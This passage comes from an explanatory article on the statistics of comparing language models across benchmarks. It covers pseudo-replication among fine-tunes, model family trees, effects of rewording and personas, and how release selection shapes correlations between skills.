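effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

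For 4,000 entries in groups of 40 with ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 4,000 / (1 + 39 × 0.5), or about 195. Adding new base models would increase it much more than adding fine-tunes to the same 100 groups, because with 100 groups it can never exceed 100 / 0.5, or 200.

The value of ρ differs between benchmarks. The five fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B described earlier had nearly equal MMLU scores but very different HumanEval scores, so ρ is probably much higher for general knowledge than for programming. The same leaderboard therefore contains fewer independent observations of knowledge than of programming.

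Pseudo-replication affects correlations somewhat less than averages. For two benchmarks that are truly unrelated, the formula uses the product of their ρ values. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the effective sample size is about 372. Chance correlations would then mostly fall within ±0.10, compared with ±0.03 for 4,000 independent models. Average correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 are far outside either range, so pseudo-replication does not undermine the evidence for a positive manifold on large leaderboards.

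Smaller factors are more vulnerable. Among *n* independent rows and *p* unrelated tests, the largest component that chance produces has an eigenvalue (its variance, where each test has a variance of 1) of about

(1 + √(*p*/*n*))²

For the 19 BBH subtasks and 4,395 models in Kearns's analysis, the largest eigenvalue expected from uncorrelated data is 1.14. With an effective sample of about 400, it is roughly 1.5. Parallel analysis that assumes 4,395 independent models could therefore keep minor factors that only reflect a few large groups of fine-tunes. Some of the five or six factors in Kearns's analysis may be of this kind.

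Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions and analysed which questions the same models tended to get right. The first dimension was overall skill, which correlated at 0.94 with accuracy. The second came largely from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose option A in 81% of its replies. Ali then reordered the options and counted an answer as correct only if the model got the question right in all four orders. A weak sign of further structure remained, but it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives. It remained in all 24 attempts when Ali instead removed five other models at random.

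### The base model as a common cause

Researchers who remove duplicates or correct the sample size still assume that one set of factors fits every group. Jin and colleagues tested this assumption. Across the whole leaderboard, three principal components captured 97% of the variance in the six benchmarks, 76% of it in the first. They then repeated the analysis for the fine-tunes of each of eight common base models and compared the three-component spaces, using a distance measure that equals 0 when two spaces are identical.

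Five of the base models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, were within 0.03 of each other. Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-0.5B differed from those five by 0.23 to 0.36. Qwen2.5-0.5B may differ partly because such a small model scores near chance on hard tests. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B are similar in size to most of the five, so size alone probably doesn't explain why they differ.

The choice of comparison group affects how well a model's missing scores can be predicted. Jin and colleagues hid some of the scores of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes and predicted them with the same statistical method, using either the other fine-tunes of that base or the entire leaderboard. The errors were clearly lower with the other fine-tunes, even though that group was smaller.

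They went on to treat the base model as a common cause of all its fine-tunes' abilities. In their model, benchmark scores are the same weighted sums of three abilities for every base, but the abilities can affect each other by different amounts in different bases:

abilities = base-specific effects of abilities on each other + independent influences

benchmark scores = common weights × abilities

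For four base models, the best-fitting arrangement of skills ran from general reasoning to instruction following to advanced mathematics. Scores could therefore also correlate positively because improving one skill improves the next, without a single ability behind them all. As a check, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems rose. The models may only have become better at presenting answers in the required form, so the gain need not mean better mathematical reasoning.

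The general-reasoning factor was less stable than the link from instruction following to mathematics. When the researchers added two smaller base models, the factor became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. The results can therefore depend on which base models are included, even when the analysis accounts for the base model.

As with repeated training runs, pretraining scale is the same for all 332 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, so it could not explain a strong correlation between their benchmark scores, although differences in the amount and quality of later training could.

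### Family trees of models

Grouping models by base model does not account for some models within a group being more closely related than others, or for the groups themselves, which may also be related. Biologists have a similar problem with species, and linguists with languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that phylogenetic comparative methods treat species and languages as descendants of common ancestors instead of as independent data points.

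The simplest model assumes that a trait drifts randomly along the branches of a family tree, so the covariance between two species is proportional to the length of the branches they share. A researcher can supply those covariances to a regression or factor analysis. Another method, independent contrasts, compares differences between close relatives. For AI models, a researcher could take pairs of fine-tunes, where the two models in each pair share a base model and different pairs have separate ancestries. The researcher would then calculate the difference in each benchmark score within each pair and correlate those differences across pairs. Subtracting the scores removes what both models inherited from their base model.

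Both methods need a tree, and developers often don't publish one. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, inferred trees for 111 open and 45 closed models from how they continue short pieces of text. The method adapts a measure that geneticists use for populations. For two models, the similarity is

Σ P₁(*a*|*g*) P₂(*a*|*g*) / √[Σ P₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ P₂(*a*|*g*)²]

where P(*a*|*g*) is the share of a model's attempts that continue text *g* with *a*. The sums run over all texts and continuations, and the distance between two models is minus the logarithm of the similarity. Yax and colleagues found that 128 texts with 32 attempts each gave a good balance of cost and precision. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently.

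For five Mistral derivatives with a known history, the method recovered the correct tree from mathematical text. With programming text, it recovered the right branches but misplaced the root. Across the larger collection, models mostly clustered by family. *LLM DNA* (2025) reports similar clusters in a tree of 305 models based on a different measure of behaviour. It also reports close connections that developers may not have documented.

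Distances between models also predict benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues predicted the scores of each family from the other families, and the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.68 on average. Models with similar outputs therefore tend to have similar scores, but not necessarily because they share ancestry. Two unrelated models that are both good at mathematics will often continue a solution in the same way. Correcting benchmark scores for these distances might remove some of the ability that the factor was supposed to measure.

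Model histories differ from biological ones in several ways. An ancestor such as Mistral 7B is usually still available and appears in the same table as its descendants. Merges have two or more parents, so their history is a network instead of a tree. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives and found that fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which is the opposite of what random drift would produce. They compared models' published descriptions and labels, so the finding may not apply to benchmark scores, but developers who fine-tune for the same purpose probably push scores in the same direction.

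Models can also be related without sharing parameters. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, can link models from different companies, and so can shared training text. In the *PhyloLM* trees, Pythia, OPT and a small Falcon model are close together. They come from three developers, but all three learned from versions of the same web archive, Common Crawl.

Studies disagree about how much more similar errors are among models from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size, more often choose the same wrong answer. So do accurate models, even when they differ in other ways. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 models on rough numerical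 estimates, or about 0.65 with measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Pairs from the same family were not clearly more alike than other pairs. With only 15 models, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that keeping one row per family would not make the rows independent.

### Changes of wording

Researchers could also enlarge a data set by giving one model the same questions in many wordings and entering its scores on each version as a separate row. Rewording resembles measurement error, since the model's parameters stay the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on reworded MMLU questions than on the originals, while five did about as well and one did better. The models' ranking stayed largely the same.

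*FormInv* (2026) found less stable rankings for nine models on reworded mathematics problems. GPT-4o tied for the fewest failures when the researchers changed the order of a comparison, but came seventh when they replaced a term with its definition. Claude Sonnet rose from seventh to third between the same two tests. In the smaller of two problem sets, the rank correlations between eight kinds of rewording ranged from 0.06 to 0.84. The most extreme reversals involved kinds of rewording with only 24 and 26 problems, where one more failure raises a model's failure rate by about four percentage points.

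If the effects of wording are random, averaging scores over several versions reduces them. Suppose the variance between models is 100 and the variance from wording is 25. One wording then gives a reliability of 100 / 125, or 0.80, and the average of four gives 100 / 106.25, or 0.94. Averaging will not remove an effect that always goes in the same direction, such as when a model scores lower on every unfamiliar version because it has memorised the original. That drop is a lasting difference between models and should be measured separately.

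A factor analysis of many wordings given to one model cannot show how models differ. Each score is the sum of several parts:

score = benchmark average + model effect + wording effect + noise

With only one model, the model effect is the same in every row, so it adds nothing to any covariance. The correlations then show only whether wordings that help on one benchmark also help on another. Similarly, testing one person on 100 days might reveal a factor for sleep or concentration, but not how that person's intelligence compares with anyone else's.

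Repeated answers from one model confirm that the two kinds of variation are different. In the study of numerical estimates, the errors in repeated answers from the same model correlated at only −0.01 to 0.03, after subtracting the average error on each question. Ali detected no structure in 12 sets of repeated answers from single models. Structure did appear when all the questions in a round had the same worked examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B tended to copy the answer letters in those examples, so it got questions with the same correct letter right or wrong together. A factor analysis of such data would find a real pattern, but one caused by the choice of examples.

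### Personas and questionnaires

Unlike a change of wording, a persona prompt asks the model to answer as somebody else. Some studies treat each persona as a simulated respondent and use many of them to imitate a survey. Correlations across personas show which traits the model associates with each other, but they depend on which personas the researcher invents. For example, a researcher could ask one model to solve problems as pupils of every age from 6 to 12 would. If the model plays the parts well, its scores should rise with the pretended age on every test, producing a positive manifold even though there is only one model.

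In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects such as personality, emotion, values and well-being. The models answered under several conditions, including once with no stated identity and once with the persona of a typical human. Each model remained one row in the data, so the analysis described differences between models.

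When no identity was stated, the first principal component explained 47.1% of the variance in the 45 questionnaire scores, and the second explained 12.0%. The first component's share is close to the 55% for cognitive tests in the British sample described earlier. But most of the questionnaire items have no correct answer, so the component is very unlikely to measure problem-solving ability.

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the first component partly as a willingness to claim human experiences. When the models answered as a typical human, they disagreed less on many statements about inner life. A score based on the statements whose disagreement shrank correlated at 0.86 with the first component. People who did not know the hypothesis also rated 300 of the statements. Statements they rated as more about inner experience tended to correlate more positively with the component, while those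 they rated as more socially desirable tended to correlate more negatively. Six such ratings together explained only 22% of the variation in those correlations, so much of the component's meaning remains unclear.

Models trained by the same company sometimes scored very differently on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were further apart, at 5.5 and −7.5.

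The scoring method may have strengthened the component. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each questionnaire's answers by their loadings on that questionnaire's first factor, instead of using the scoring rules written for people. An answering habit that affected every questionnaire would likely dominate many of those first factors and so make the 45 scores correlate. The direction of each score was also arbitrary, so the 47% does not imply a positive manifold.

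Response style is less likely to affect scores on ability benchmarks, because their questions have correct answers. A habit changes a model's score only if it changes how often the model is right, as a preference for option A does.

### Populations for different claims

Different claims need different rows, and each choice has its own weakness.

| Claim | Suitable individuals | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
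| Some released models are better overall than others | Released models, with few near-copies | Companies choose what to release |
| The next model in a family will have certain scores | Earlier models in the family, supported by other families | Few models, and recipes change |
| A particular mechanism links a model's skills | Altered copies of one model | Other models may work differently |

Released models are the natural population for someone choosing a model, because they are the only options. Describing how they differ does not require a random sample of all possible models. Near-copies still distort the description, because 332 fine-tunes of one base model influence the factor far more than most people choosing a model would want. A researcher can reduce this distortion by keeping one model per base or by giving each entry in a group of *m* near-copies a weight of 1/*m*.

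Keeping fewer models makes correlations between benchmarks less precise. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats the advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, since results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are chosen. Even with 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.27. A table with one leading model per company might not have many more than 15.

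How a study handles provenance also affects which models rank at the top. After Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by general ability, adjusting for size, model type and contributor, only one model from the original top 1% remained there. About 90% stayed in the top tenth. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable as a broad order, but not for picking the best model.

The objection that released models are a selected set is serious when researchers draw conclusions about AI models in general. Kearns cites evidence that companies' selective reporting has distorted Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. Selecting models for release can also change the correlations between skills. Suppose two skills follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5 among all the models companies train. If companies release only the half with the higher combined score, the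 correlation among released models is 0.04. Two unrelated skills would correlate at −0.47 after the same selection.

Selecting models for release by total score tends to hide a general factor. But selection can also strengthen one if the standard for release rises over time. A company that releases a model only when it beats the previous one on every benchmark will produce a series whose scores all rise together, even if it made the improvements separately. Without results for unreleased models, outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

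Earlier models in a family are usually the best guide to the next one because they share much of its training recipe. The lower errors from predicting within the Qwen2.5-14B group support using them. However, many families have only a few sizes, and a new generation may use different data or much more reinforcement learning. Yax and colleagues' predictions for families outside their training data show that other families are informative too. A multilevel model can combine both sources by estimating a separate trend for each family and pulling uncertain estimates towards the average trend.

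Finding a mechanism inside one model requires changing that model. For example, a researcher could disable different internal components in copies of the model and measure which scores change together. These experiments all start from the same model and can provide evidence about causes. They can mislead if a change damages something basic, such as the ability to produce grammatical sentences, because every score would fall for that reason alone. The researcher would also have to repeat the experiment in other models before claiming that the mechanism explains differences between them.
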